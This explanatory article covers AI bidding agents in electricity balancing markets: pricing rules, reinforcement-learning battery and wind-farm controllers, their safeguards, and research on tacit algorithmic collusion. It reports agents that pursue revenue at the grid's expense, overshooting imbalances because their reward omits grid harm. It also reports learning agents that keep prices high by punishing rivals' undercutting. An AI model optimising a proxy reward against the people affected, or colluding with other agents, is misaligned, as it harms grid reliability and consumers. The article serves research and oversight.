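# Safety of autonomous AI agents bidding in electricity balancing markets

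## How balancing markets and imbalance settlement work

In an electricity balancing market, the operator of a power grid buys energy at the last moment to keep supply equal to demand. In imbalance settlement, the operator charges or pays firms for producing or consuming more or less than they had scheduled. Prices in both can change within minutes, which suits software and also batteries, since a battery can switch from charging to discharging in seconds. An autonomous bidding agent decides what to offer, or when to charge and discharge, without a person approving each step. Some agents follow hand-written rules, while learned agents get their strategy from training on data or simulated trading. How either kind can affect prices or the grid depends on the market's rules. Under many of the European rules, the operator pays a firm for departing from its schedule when doing so helps the system.

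### Why supply must match demand at every moment

A grid's wires store almost no energy. When customers draw more power than generators feed in, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the turbines and generators spinning in step across the grid, which slows them down. A surplus speeds them up. The frequency of the alternating current follows their speed, so it shows whether the whole interconnected area has too little or too much power. The European standard is 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second.

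The system operator, such as TenneT in the Netherlands or Elia in Belgium, runs the transmission grid and keeps it in balance. Small drifts in frequency are routine. Operators in continental Europe treat 49.95 to 50.05 Hz as the standard range, and their target allows 15,000 minutes a year outside it. The grid missed that target in 2023 and met it in 2025, with 13,922 minutes outside the range, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of system operators. Great Britain, whose grid is smaller and has less spinning mass to absorb a disturbance, uses a range four times as wide.

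If frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), this starts at 49 Hz in continental Europe with 5% of national load, and the cuts must total about 45% by the time frequency reaches 48 Hz. The British threshold is 48.8 Hz, which frequency reached on 9 August 2019. The energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) traced the event to a lightning strike, after which two large power stations and many small generators disconnected almost simultaneously. According to a government review, *GB Power System* (2019), the initial loss was about 2,100 MW, while the operator held 1,000 MW of fast response. The automatic scheme disconnected about 973 MW of demand, affecting more than a million customers. The causes were technical and unrelated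 to trading, but operators size their reserves for a credible loss, so a larger loss from any cause can lead to customers being disconnected.

### Market roles and reserve products

Two kinds of firm deal with the system operator. A balance responsible party must keep to its schedule of supply and demand, and pays or receives money for any deviation. Every supplier or buyer with a grid connection must belong to one. A balancing service provider sells the operator energy or reserve capacity to correct imbalances, after passing a technical test to prove that its equipment can respond in time. One company can hold both roles and use the same battery for both.

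The reserves act in sequence. Units that provide frequency containment reserve (FCR) measure the frequency themselves and adjust their output, typically within 30 seconds. This stops the frequency from drifting further but doesn't return it to 50 Hz. Frequency restoration reserve then brings it back and frees the containment reserve for the next disturbance. A computer in the control centre manages the automatic form (aFRR), sending providers new instructions every 4 to 10 seconds. Belgian aFRR providers have five minutes to reach full output. Control-room staff activate the manual form (mFRR) when an imbalance is large or long-lasting.

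Operators buy these reserves in two steps. They first pay for capacity, so that a plant is available, and then for the energy it delivers when called. *Balancing markets* (TenneT) describes a daily capacity auction whose aFRR winners must then submit energy bids. Providers without a contract may add "free" bids to the same list, so a provider that loses the capacity auction can still set the energy price.

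### One quarter-hour from start to finish

The settlement period is the interval over which an operator totals and prices deviations. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2195* (2017) set it at 15 minutes but allowed exemptions.

In the day and hours before a quarter-hour delivery period, such as 14:00 to 14:15, balance responsible parties buy and sell energy so that their planned supply matches their planned demand. The *Balancing Roadmap* from Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, explains that the intraday markets close shortly before delivery and positions become final. A firm's imbalance is the difference between its final position and what it actually produces or consumes.

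At 14:00 clouds cover part of the country and solar output falls below forecast, leaving the operator's area 100 MW short. This shortfall is the system imbalance, the difference between actual supply and demand in the area before the operator activates reserves. No meter measures it directly, so Elia calculates it in *Imbalance prices 1'* from the unplanned flow across Belgium's borders and the reserves already activated.

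The operator has ranked the energy bids by price in a merit order list. Suppose it holds two upward bids:

- 60 MW at €90 per MWh
- 60 MW at €180 per MWh

The operator accepts all of the cheaper bid and 40 MW of the more expensive one. Under marginal pricing, the most expensive accepted bid sets the price for all providers. The balancing energy price is therefore €180 per MWh, even for the provider that bid €90. If the shortage stays at 100 MW for the full 15 minutes, the providers together deliver 25 MWh and earn €4,500.

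The imbalance price is the price per MWh at which the operator settles deviations from schedule. In this simple case it equals the balancing energy price. A portfolio that ended the quarter-hour 8 MWh short paid 8 × €180 = €1,440. A battery owner who had scheduled nothing saw the shortage and discharged at 10 MW throughout, earning €450 for a surplus of 2.5 MWh. The 100 MW shortage, or 25 MWh over the quarter-hour, is what remained after the battery had helped, so the short portfolios were 27.5 MWh short in total. They paid €4,950, of which €450 went to the battery owner and €4,500 to the reserve providers.

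If the battery had delivered 50 MW instead of 10 MW, the shortage would have shrunk to 60 MW, the cheaper bid would have been enough to cover it, and the price would have fallen to €90. If it had delivered 150 MW, the area would have had a surplus of 40 MW. An overshoot is a combined response larger than the imbalance it was meant to correct, which leaves the system unbalanced in the other direction.

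When the system has a surplus, the operator activates downward bids, in which providers offer to generate less or consume more. A gas plant saves fuel by generating less, so it may pay the operator for the reduction. A provider that saves nothing may demand payment instead, in which case the price turns negative. During a surplus, firms with unscheduled extra energy receive a low price for it, or have to pay if the price is negative.

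In practice, reserves take time to ramp up, so the operator may activate parts of several bids at once. TenneT warns in *Merit order list* that the price can therefore be higher than the list alone would suggest. Neighbouring countries also cancel out opposite imbalances before activating reserves, and they exchange bids over the European platforms PICASSO (for aFRR) and MARI (for mFRR). Since Belgium joined PICASSO in November 2024, a bid from abroad can set the price there.

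### Selling reserves and implicit balancing

The battery in the example was used for implicit balancing, also called passive or smart balancing, which means deliberately deviating from schedule to earn the imbalance price. It did this without selling anything to the operator. Offering the same 2.5 MWh as an aFRR bid would have been explicit balancing. Both routes could pay €180 per MWh, but they differ in who controls the battery.

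A reserve provider commits in advance, passes a test and follows the operator's signal, so the operator knows how much power it can call on. An implicit balancer makes no such commitment. Its owner, or the owner's software, decides when to start and stop, and learns the final price only after the quarter-hour ends. The operator sees the effect on the system imbalance but does not control it.

Operators accept this loss of control for the benefits of implicit balancing. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) argue in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* that it brings in equipment that cannot take part in the reserve markets, often at lower cost, and can spare the operator expensive activations. Elia's *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025) lists serving such equipment as one of five aims for the future Belgian price.

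Whether a country welcomes implicit balancing depends partly on how its system operator works. TenneT balances reactively, waiting for an imbalance to appear and letting the market remove part of it. A proactive operator forecasts imbalances and activates slower reserves in advance, so firms that change their plans at the last minute can disrupt its own. This pattern has exceptions. In a survey by the consultancy Compass Lexecon for its *Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026), five of fifteen proactive operators said that firms in their area may take open positions, and two of five reactive ones reported legal barriers to doing so. Norway forbids implicit balancing by law and contract. Tolstrup and colleagues doubt that prohibitions fully work, since the imbalance price still creates an incentive to deviate. A firm that discovers a helpful deviation in its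 own portfolio can leave it uncorrected.

### How the imbalance price treats short and long firms

The example used single pricing, in which short and long firms face the same price. Under dual pricing, the operator sets one price for short firms and another for long firms, which usually removes most of the reward for a helpful deviation. Single pricing is the European default. Compass Lexecon counted 24 countries that used it in June 2026 and three that used dual pricing (the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal).

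Even those three apply it only in some quarter-hours, when the operator has activated reserves in both directions. In Spain that happens about two thirds of the time. The Dutch rule turns on a "regulation state", which TenneT explains in *Balance delta*. If reserves moved both ways, TenneT looks at the minute-by-minute series of upward minus downward activation. A series that only rises counts as upward regulation and one that only falls as downward regulation. Anything else brings dual pricing. Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, set out the resulting prices:

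| Regulation state | Price for a short firm | Price for a long firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no activation | Mid-price | Mid-price |
| +1: upward | Upward price | Upward price |
| −1: downward | Downward price | Downward price |
| 2: both ways, no steady trend | Higher of mid-price and upward price | Lower of mid-price and downward price |

The mid-price is the average of the first upward and the first downward bid on the list. If TenneT had also needed a downward bid at €20 for a few minutes in the example quarter-hour, and the state had been 2, the mid-price would have been €55. The short portfolio would still have paid €180 per MWh, but the battery would have received €20 per MWh, a total of €50 instead of €450. The battery's owner cannot be sure of the state until the period is over.

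There is little evidence on whether single or dual pricing keeps the grid better balanced. Between 2022 and mid-2025, system imbalances averaged 2.9% of load in countries with single pricing and 2.2% in those with dual pricing, but Compass Lexecon did not adjust for market size or energy mix and draws no causal conclusion. In Switzerland, by contrast, imbalances fell after the country moved to single pricing in January 2026. The change was meant to reward firms for helping the whole area and not only for balancing themselves, according to Swissgrid's *New pricing mechanism for balancing energy from 2026* (2025). Average imbalance volume in the first two months was 23.6% lower than in December 2025, but this compares only two winter months with one, and the weather could account for part of the drop.

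### Marginal and volume-weighted prices

Settlement rules must also specify how to combine the reserve prices from a 15-minute period into one imbalance price. The aFRR controllers in Belgium and the Netherlands work in four-second cycles, so each period contains 225 cycles, each with its own price. The marginal approach sets the imbalance price at that of the most expensive activation, while the volume-weighted approach averages the prices, weighted by the energy the operator used in each cycle.

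With a constant shortage of 100 MW, marginal and volume-weighted pricing both give an imbalance price of €180/MWh, because every cycle has the same price. If the shortage is instead 100 MW for five minutes and 50 MW for the remaining ten, the price is €180/MWh in the first period and €90/MWh in the second, and each period uses 8.3 MWh. The marginal imbalance price is still €180/MWh, but the volume-weighted price is €135/MWh, so the portfolio that is 8 MWh short would pay €1,080 under volume-weighted pricing instead of €1,440.

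Marginal pricing sends a stronger signal than averaging, but a brief peak can set the price for the whole period. Elia found that in 8% of quarter-hours in 2023, the Belgian price did not properly reflect average conditions. One cause was a steep list of downward bids, because a momentary peak forced the controller to activate bids far down the list even when the average imbalance was small. Averaging reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If neighbours cancel out nearly all of an area's imbalance, the few cycles that still carry a price determine the average, as ENTSO-E notes in *TSOs' Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology (ISHM)* (2026). Prices also form in seconds while bills cover a quarter of an hour, which gives a fast battery an opportunity to influence the price it earns.

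Many countries mix the two methods. Karimi Madahi and colleagues describe the Belgian price as volume-weighted, while Elia refers to the highest price of the energy it used. These descriptions are compatible because the aFRR price that enters the comparison is itself a volume-weighted average, as Elia's *Balancing Energy volume and price components 15'* shows. Finland had a similar hybrid until 1 June 2026. It then moved to volume weighting for periods in which both kinds of reserve act in the dominant direction, according to Fingrid's *Change in determining the imbalance price for balance responsible parties* (2026).

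Operators may add other elements to the imbalance price formula. Since November 2024, the Belgian formula has had a cap, a floor and a deadband. The deadband is a range of small imbalances within which the system counts as balanced for pricing. The formula also keeps an older surcharge, alpha, which strengthens the price signal when an imbalance is large and persistent.

### What traders can see during the quarter-hour

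Implicit balancing requires timely information about the state of the system. EU law obliges operators to publish this within 30 minutes of real time, a deadline too late for traders to respond in the same settlement period. Some operators publish much sooner and in more detail. Elia publishes a running estimate of the imbalance price every minute, so the estimate for 11:49 covers the period since 11:45. TenneT publishes the amount and price of the reserve it has activated in each direction, updated every minute with a delay of a few minutes. It also publishes the aFRR merit order in steps of 10 MW, so a trader can estimate how far the price would move if the imbalance grew or shrank.

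None of these figures is final. TenneT publishes mid-minute snapshots, but the bill is calculated from the four-second results. An agent that acts on these figures is forecasting a price from partial, slightly old data, at the same time as every rival with the same feed. Compass Lexecon found that operators worried about strategic behaviour delay the data by 10 to 15 minutes.

### Great Britain, the United States and Australia

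Great Britain's system resembles the European model, with some differences. The settlement period lasts 30 minutes, and firms fix their contract positions an hour before it starts. The operator then accepts offers from individual power stations and batteries in the Balancing Mechanism and pays each the price it asked, not a common marginal price. Firms settle deviations from their contract positions at a single imbalance price, which reflects the most expensive balancing actions. Large units must follow their declared output schedules, which leaves less scope for implicit balancing.

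In most of the United States, an independent system operator runs the market and dispatch together. Generators and batteries submit offers. About every five minutes, a central optimisation sets their output and a price for each location on the grid. A firm settles any difference from its day-ahead position at the real-time price, and a unit that deviates from its dispatch instructions can also face penalties.

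Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the eastern and southern states, has no balance responsible parties in the European sense. All energy passes through a central pool at a spot price that the operator sets and settles every five minutes, and generators may revise the quantities in their offers until shortly before dispatch. Separate markets supply frequency control. Since June 2025 the operator has also charged units whose deviations hurt the frequency and paid those whose deviations helped it. An agent with market power in the American and Australian markets would therefore exercise it mainly through its offers, while one in a European market can also use energy it has not offered.

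## How bidding agents learn, and how far they are in use

A battery owner who wants to earn the imbalance price must decide minute by minute whether to charge, discharge or wait, before knowing the final price. Reinforcement learning trains software to make these decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its strategy to favour actions that earned high rewards. Most of the research described here uses Belgian data, and almost all of it took place in simulation.

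### What one battery agent observes and does

Hendrickx, Pavirani and Develder (2026), in *Multi-market value-stacking*, trained an agent to run a simulated 10 MW, 20 MWh battery that sells frequency containment reserve and earns the imbalance price at the same time. A separate program fixes the reserve commitment for each four-hour block, and the agent trades with the remaining power.

Suppose the commitment is 6 MW. Belgian rules require the battery to be able to sustain that output for 25 minutes in either direction, which takes 2.5 MWh. It must therefore hold between 2.5 and 17.5 MWh throughout the block, and the agent has 4 MW to trade with. Every minute the agent receives:

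- Elia's running indication of the imbalance price, with the minute, quarter-hour and month
- the energy in the battery and the share of the daily wear allowance already used
- the distance to the present and upcoming energy limits, the current and next reserve commitments, and the time left in the block

It then charges, discharges or stays idle. The reward for that minute is a sum of four terms:

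r = r_imb + r_soe + r_cycle + r_override

The first term is the revenue from imbalance settlement, the second is a penalty for approaching or crossing an energy limit, and the last is a penalty for each time a safety mechanism corrects the agent. The wear term, r_cycle, equals −λ × max(0, C − C_max), where C is the energy discharged over the past 24 hours divided by the battery's capacity. C_max is about 1.15, which corresponds to 420 full cycles a year. A 20 MWh battery that has discharged 20 MWh has C = 1 and incurs no penalty. If it has discharged 25 MWh, C is 1.25 and the penalty is 0.10 × λ. By choosing λ, the designers decide how much revenue the agent should give up to reduce battery wear.

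### How training changes the strategy

Hendrickx and colleagues used a double deep Q-network. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its best strategy. A neural network estimates the Q-value of each of the three actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

A battery that discharges 4 MW for one minute at €180 per MWh earns €12. Suppose the network's estimate of the battery's future earnings is €2,000 if it discharges now and €2,015 if it keeps the energy. Discharging is then worth €2,012 (€12 plus €2,000), which is less than the €2,015 from waiting, so the agent waits. In this way, a trained agent can give up an immediate profit for a larger one later.

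Before training, the estimates are arbitrary. The training program replays past days, and the agent takes some actions at random so that it encounters outcomes its current strategy would miss. After each step the program computes a target for the action taken:

y = r + γ × Q′(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that slightly reduces the value of later rewards. If the network had valued discharging at €2,020 and the target is €2,012, the program changes the network's weights to shrink the €8 gap. After many repetitions, frequent high prices at 18:00 raise the estimated value of holding energy at 17:00. The agent starts saving energy for the evening without being explicitly programmed to do so.

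Q′ is a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. An ordinary deep Q-network uses the same copy to choose the best next action and to estimate its value. If that estimate is too high by chance, the action is more likely to be chosen, and the error enters the training target. The double version chooses the action with one copy and estimates its value with the other, which reduces this upward bias.

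The agent trained on the first 20 days of each month of 2022, and the researchers tested it on the last days of each month. The battery earned €3.06 million with a reserve commitment that varied from block to block, 7.56% more than with the best constant commitment. This gain is an upper bound, because the program chose the varying commitments using prices and frequencies that a real owner would not yet have known.

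### Price thresholds, forecasts and combinations

A much simpler controller charges the battery below one fixed price and discharges it above another. Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Policy Correction Framework for Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Arbitrage Strategies*, set the two thresholds at €11 and €179 per MWh, the quartiles of Belgian imbalance prices in 2023. In their simulation, this rule earned €341 a day per MWh of battery capacity, and a deep Q-network earned €413. A "distributional" network, which estimates the range of possible returns instead of only the average, earned €451. The rule is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the time of day or the battery's charge level, and better tuning might close part of the gap.

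Other controllers use model predictive control, which optimises over forecasts. At the start of each quarter-hour, the controller forecasts the system imbalance for the coming periods. It uses the merit order to work out which reserves the operator would activate and what price would result, then finds the battery schedule with the highest expected profit. It carries out only the first quarter-hour of that schedule and repeats the calculation with new forecasts. The calculation includes the battery's own output, so it allows for the battery's effect on the price.

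Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Implicit Balancing*, compared this method with a learned agent on 2023 data. With a realistic forecaster, the learned agent earned 33.6% more than the optimiser for a 1 MW battery and 138.5% more for a 50 MW one. The agent could change its decision every minute, while the optimiser held its decision for 15 minutes. The optimiser's market model also left out the manual reserves that Elia activates in advance. Calculation time was a further obstacle to optimising every minute. With 20 forecast scenarios for the 50 MW battery, one calculation took 37 seconds, against 0.024 seconds for the agent. With perfect foresight, and only in periods without those advance activations, the optimiser always outperformed the agent. Its worse results with realistic forecasts were therefore due to its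 forecasts, its market model and its coarse time step.

The same researchers then gave a learned agent the optimiser's recommendation as an extra input, which it did not have to follow. The combined agent mostly followed the recommendation at the start of a quarter-hour and departed from it as real-time data became a better predictor of the final price. With the 1 MW battery, it earned 16% more than learning alone and 54% more than optimisation alone. With the 50 MW battery, it earned only 5% more than learning alone, because the simplified market model produced poor recommendations for a battery large enough to influence which reserves Elia activated.

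### A wind farm that learns when to curtail

A wind farm can reduce its output, known as curtailment, but unlike a battery, it cannot store the energy for later. Curtailing pays when the area has a surplus and the imbalance price is negative. Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026), in *Every minute counts*, trained agents for this task with operating data from Norther, a 370 MW offshore wind farm in Belgium. They used 18 months of data from 2022 and 2023 for training and the following six months for testing.

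Their simulator replayed the historical system imbalance, added the farm's own deviation and recalculated the price from the merit order. The learned agents used ordinary and distributional versions of soft actor-critic. In this method, one network proposes an output level and another estimates its value. The researchers compared the agents with a farm that never curtailed and with a threshold controller they describe as common in industry. The controller cut output to the minimum when the estimated price fell below −€186 per MWh, produced all it could above €230 and otherwise followed the schedule. The table gives the average imbalance cost in euros per MW of installed capacity per quarter-hour, with revenues shown as negative numbers.

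| Control method | New setting every 15 minutes | New setting every minute |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Price threshold | 2.57 | 1.47 |
| Soft actor-critic | 1.81 | −0.02 |
| Distributional soft actor-critic | 1.78 | −0.12 |

Without control, forecast errors for the whole farm cost about €1,190 per quarter-hour. With the best agent, that cost became a revenue of about €44. Much of the improvement came from acting on fresh data. The threshold controller with one-minute settings did better than either learned agent with 15-minute settings.

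### How an agent can fail on its own

The simplest way to train an agent is to replay recorded prices as if its own actions could not change them. Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues note that earlier learned agents for implicit balancing relied on this assumption, and Bruninx and colleagues list the 10 MW battery agent of Hendrickx and colleagues among those that ignore their own effect on prices. For a small battery, the error may hardly matter. In the earlier example of a 100 MW shortage, 10 MW of extra output left the price at €180 per MWh, but 50 MW lowered it to €90. An agent trained on the recorded price would expect €2,250 from discharging a 50 MW battery for that quarter-hour but receive €1,125.

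A simulator that recalculates the price, like the one for the wind farm, removes this error. But it still replays everyone else's past behaviour, so the agent never faces rivals that respond to it.

Rare prices cause a different kind of failure. In some situations, the distributional battery agent from 2024 charged or stood idle at prices above €1,000 per MWh, or discharged at prices below −€400. Prices above €1,000 made up 0.04% of the 2023 data, or about three and a half hours a year. Karimi Madahi and colleagues trained the agent for 50,000 simulated days, but they drew these from only 240 real days, and repeating each one about 200 times added no new extremes. In situations that are rare in the training data, the network can overestimate the value of a bad action, and the error can go uncorrected. Charging at a very high price can also harm the grid, because such a price usually signals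 a serious shortage, which charging makes worse.

Market rules can change after an agent is trained. Bruninx and colleagues trained and tested their agents under the Belgian price formula that applied before the country joined PICASSO and MARI, so their results do not show how well the agents would perform under the current one. The current formula has a deadband for system imbalances from −25 to 25 MW, and an agent trained on the old prices would misjudge periods in that range until its owner retrained it. Recalculating old data under the new formula only partly helps, because providers may also change their bids when the rules change.

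Finally, the reward can leave out harm to the grid. None of the four terms in the battery agent's reward measures the system imbalance. Revenue often serves as an imperfect substitute, because helpful deviations earn money through the imbalance price. The wind-farm agents sometimes curtailed so much that they turned a negative price positive, which the researchers count as an overshoot. The farm lost money in those quarter-hours, but the agents kept taking the risk because curtailing was profitable on average. The operator also has to activate reserves against an overshoot, and in the simulations in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026), imbalance settlement did not recover all of that cost. The loss in the agent's reward can therefore be smaller than the cost the agent causes.

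### Technical limits on an agent

Designers can restrict what an agent does without relying on its training. Hendrickx and colleagues used an action mask, which blocks any action likely to take the battery past an energy limit in the next minute. Grid frequency can still push the battery past a limit within that minute, so a second mechanism overrides the agent and brings the battery back. They discouraged battery wear with a penalty, which an agent may still incur if the revenue is high enough. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) instead set a hard limit of one full cycle a day for its agents, both in training and in use.

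A learned strategy can also be repaired afterwards. To remove the errors at extreme prices, Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues wrote down three rules:

- Charge whenever the indicated price is −€500 per MWh or lower.
- Discharge whenever it is €1,500 or higher.
- Be consistent: an agent that charges at one price must also charge at any lower price, other things being equal, and must not become less willing to charge when the battery is emptier.

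They then trained a second, smaller network to imitate the first, with an added layer that forced its output to obey the rules. The corrected strategy earned 3.2% more in simulation, and its charts no longer showed the irrational regions. But the added layer was slow, so the researchers trained the network to satisfy the rules without it and left it out in operation. This weakens the safeguard, because the rules then hold only as far as the network has learned them. The researchers also had to balance imitating the original strategy against obeying the rules, since a network that stays closer to that strategy breaks the rules more often.

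All these limits protect the battery or its owner's profit. A rule that forces discharge at €1,500, for example, does nothing to prevent an overshoot. In the wind-farm study, Bruninx and colleagues retrained their agents to be more cautious, by maximising the average of the worst 5% or worst 1% of outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. Overshoots fell by 16% and 27% respectively, and the cost savings stayed almost the same. The effect varied widely between training runs, and it was a by-product of avoiding financial losses, since the reward still contained no term for the grid.

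Trading firms also set their own limits. The Dutch competition and energy regulator ACM interviewed and surveyed firms that trade electricity and gas for delivery within 48 hours. According to ACM's *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), the firms' safeguards included caps on the price and volume of orders and a switch that stops all algorithms at once. ACM did not check whether these safeguards worked, and it warned that caps set too loose may restrict very little.

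### How widely firms use learned agents

Automated trading is now normal on European power exchanges. On EPEX, one of the largest, automated systems executed 44% of the volume in 2020 and 70% in 2024, according to a *Financial Times* article cited in *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), a publication of ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. ACER's own data show that the ratio of orders to trades in continuous intraday electricity markets grew between 2016 and 2025. The ratio counts every order submitted, changed or cancelled, so software that keeps revising its offers would raise it. Official declarations lag far behind actual use, with only 671 of 21,169 registered firms having declared algorithmic trading.

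These figures are weak evidence of how widely learned agents are used in balancing. They include bots that follow fixed rules. ACM found everything from simple rules to machine learning under the same label, but did not examine the algorithms themselves. The figures also cover only exchanges, where firms trade before delivery. Implicit balancing needs no exchange order, so it can grow without appearing in either statistic.

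There is little evidence from balancing markets. In *Algorithmic trading of real-time electricity with machine learning*, Natarajan Ganesh and Bunn (2024) call imbalance markets "less documented" than the spot and futures markets. They used machine learning to develop bidding agents for a trader with no physical assets, a gas generator and a battery, but tested them on past British data.

One learned agent controlled a real battery at live Belgian prices. From 21 to 28 January 2024, Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues ran their corrected agent on a 4 kW home battery in a test house at Ghent University. It made €5.60 a day, 6.7% less than in a simulation with the same prices. Each action took about ten seconds to compute, send and carry out. Frequent switching heated the battery and made it less efficient. For nine hours one night, a technical fault at Elia delayed the price data the agent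 needed. The trial showed that such an agent can operate outside a simulation, but a 4 kW battery is far too small to test the agent's effect on the price or the grid.

It is not publicly known how many learned agents run commercially in balancing markets or how much capacity they control. Firms have little reason to publish a profitable strategy, so such agents may not be rare even though few cases are documented. Simple controllers such as threshold rules seem to have remained common. In 2024, Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues described these rules as widely used, and in 2026 Bruninx and colleagues still called them common in industry.

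## How learning agents can sustain high prices without an agreement

The agents described so far learned against recordings of other firms' behaviour. When several agents learn in the same market, each one's profit depends on what the others are learning, and they may settle on prices that none could sustain alone. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement because each expects the others to punish undercutting. Economists worked out the conditions for tacit collusion long before software set prices. Researchers still disagree about whether learning agents meet those conditions or reach high prices by another route. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

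### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two battery owners, A and B, are the only sellers in a daily reserve auction. If both bid competitively, each earns €100 a day. If both bid high, each earns €200. If A undercuts while B bids high, A wins most of the volume and earns €300 that day. In a one-off auction, both owners would undercut, so neither would bid high.

Repetition changes this, because B can respond the next day. Let B bid high until A undercuts, and then bid competitively for good. Let δ be the weight A puts on the next period's profit, so that a euro tomorrow is worth δ euros today. It plays the same role as the discount factor γ in the training of a battery agent. A can now compare two plans:

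- Keep bidding high: 200 + 200δ + 200δ² + … = 200 / (1 − δ)
- Undercut today: 300 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 300 + 100δ / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.6, bidding high is worth €500 and undercutting €450, so A keeps its price up. With δ = 0.4, the values are €333 and €367, and A undercuts. High prices can last if

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Here the threshold is (300 − 200) / (300 − 100) = 0.5. Undercutting gains A €100 once and costs it €100 on every later day. At δ = 0.5, the gain equals the discounted total of those losses.

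The threat also has to be credible. B's threat is credible because once both sides expect competitive bids, neither can gain by bidding anything else. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) traces this permanent punishment to the economist James Friedman. Dilip Abreu later showed that shorter punishments can also work, as long as a firm that refuses to take part in one faces a new one. The fear of a price war then keeps prices up even if one never happens.

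The condition shows that high prices can last, but it doesn't show that firms will reach them. Competitive bidding is also stable for any value of δ, and people who cannot communicate often fail to coordinate. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more, though some later experiments found more of it.

### Frequent auctions, few sellers and what rivals can see

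Frequent auctions bring the discount factor δ close to 1 because the next round comes soon. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's has a δ of 0.9 in an annual auction and about 0.9997 in a daily one. Balancing energy bids can change every quarter-hour, which raises δ further. For a learned agent, the designer chooses δ. Setting it near 1 so that a battery saves energy for the evening also makes the agent patient enough, in principle, for a threat of punishment to influence its bids.

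The threshold rises with the number of sellers. Suppose n equal sellers share a collusive profit, any one of them can take all of it for one round by undercutting slightly, and competition would leave them with no profit. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.95 for twenty. In theory, even twenty sellers could sustain high prices in a daily auction, although they would find it much harder to settle on a common price. Limited capacity reduces both the gain from undercutting and the power to punish a rival, since a provider with 60 MW, for example, cannot supply all of a 100 MW market. Reserve markets often have few sellers because each must pass the operator's technical test.

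Imperfect observation makes collusion harder to sustain. If B needs two days to notice that it has lost business to A, A earns the extra €100 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.71. Delay matters little when δ is 0.9997, but ambiguity can still be a problem. A low price in a reserve auction may mean that a rival has undercut, or only that the operator needed less reserve that day. Punishing every low price starts price wars when nobody has cheated, but ignoring low prices encourages cheating. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that collusion can survive this ambiguity, but only if firms sometimes punish when nobody has cheated, which costs them part of the extra profit.

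### The experiment behind the debate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could learn such behaviour by itself. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each used a Q-learning agent to choose one of 15 prices based on both firms' prices in the previous period. This gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. Each agent stored its estimates for these combinations in a table instead of a neural network. The agents chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often as training went on. They could not communicate, and their only goal was profit.

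The researchers measured the result with a profit gain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the battery example, where the monopoly profit would be €200, a daily profit of €185 would be a gain of 85%. That was also the average gain over 1,000 sessions of the paper's main experiment.

They then tested whether the agents punished price cuts. After training, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single period and let both continue with their learned strategies. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival typically cut its own price to about 1.54. The competitive price in this model is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Both agents' prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profit of the agent that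 made it by 3–4%.

Other results followed the theory fairly closely. In this model, permanent punishment could sustain the monopoly price only if δ was above about 0.4. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, part of which came from the coarse price grid. Agents without memory, which cannot punish anyone, also earned little extra. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Random changes in demand reduced the baseline gain to between 70% and 80%, and letting a competitor enter and leave at random reduced it to below 60%.

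Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for electricity. The agents saw each other's exact prices, which bidders in an auction usually do not. Learning also took about 850,000 periods on average in a typical configuration, which would be 24 years if each period were a quarter-hour.

### Punishment or poor exploration

High prices could also arise because the agents never learned that undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and froze their strategies after training. They found the same pattern after a forced price cut, which was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the pairs, which a firm trying to keep prices high would have little reason to do.

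Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain this by the structure of the learned strategies. In 914 pairs of agents, all 225 situations led back to the same pair of prices or the same short cycle. These agents return to their usual prices after any disturbance, whether or not one of them has cheated. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible plan against a partner's fixed strategy would raise an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. A single price cut does not raise profit, but a longer plan that anticipates the partner's reactions does. The agents never found such plans because they explored less as training went on. They kept revisiting a few familiar situations, and their estimates for the rest stayed nearly arbitrary.

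A further test paired agents from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 when agents were paired with those they had trained with to 0.13 when they were paired with agents from other runs. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they rematched agents but left learning on. In their test, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

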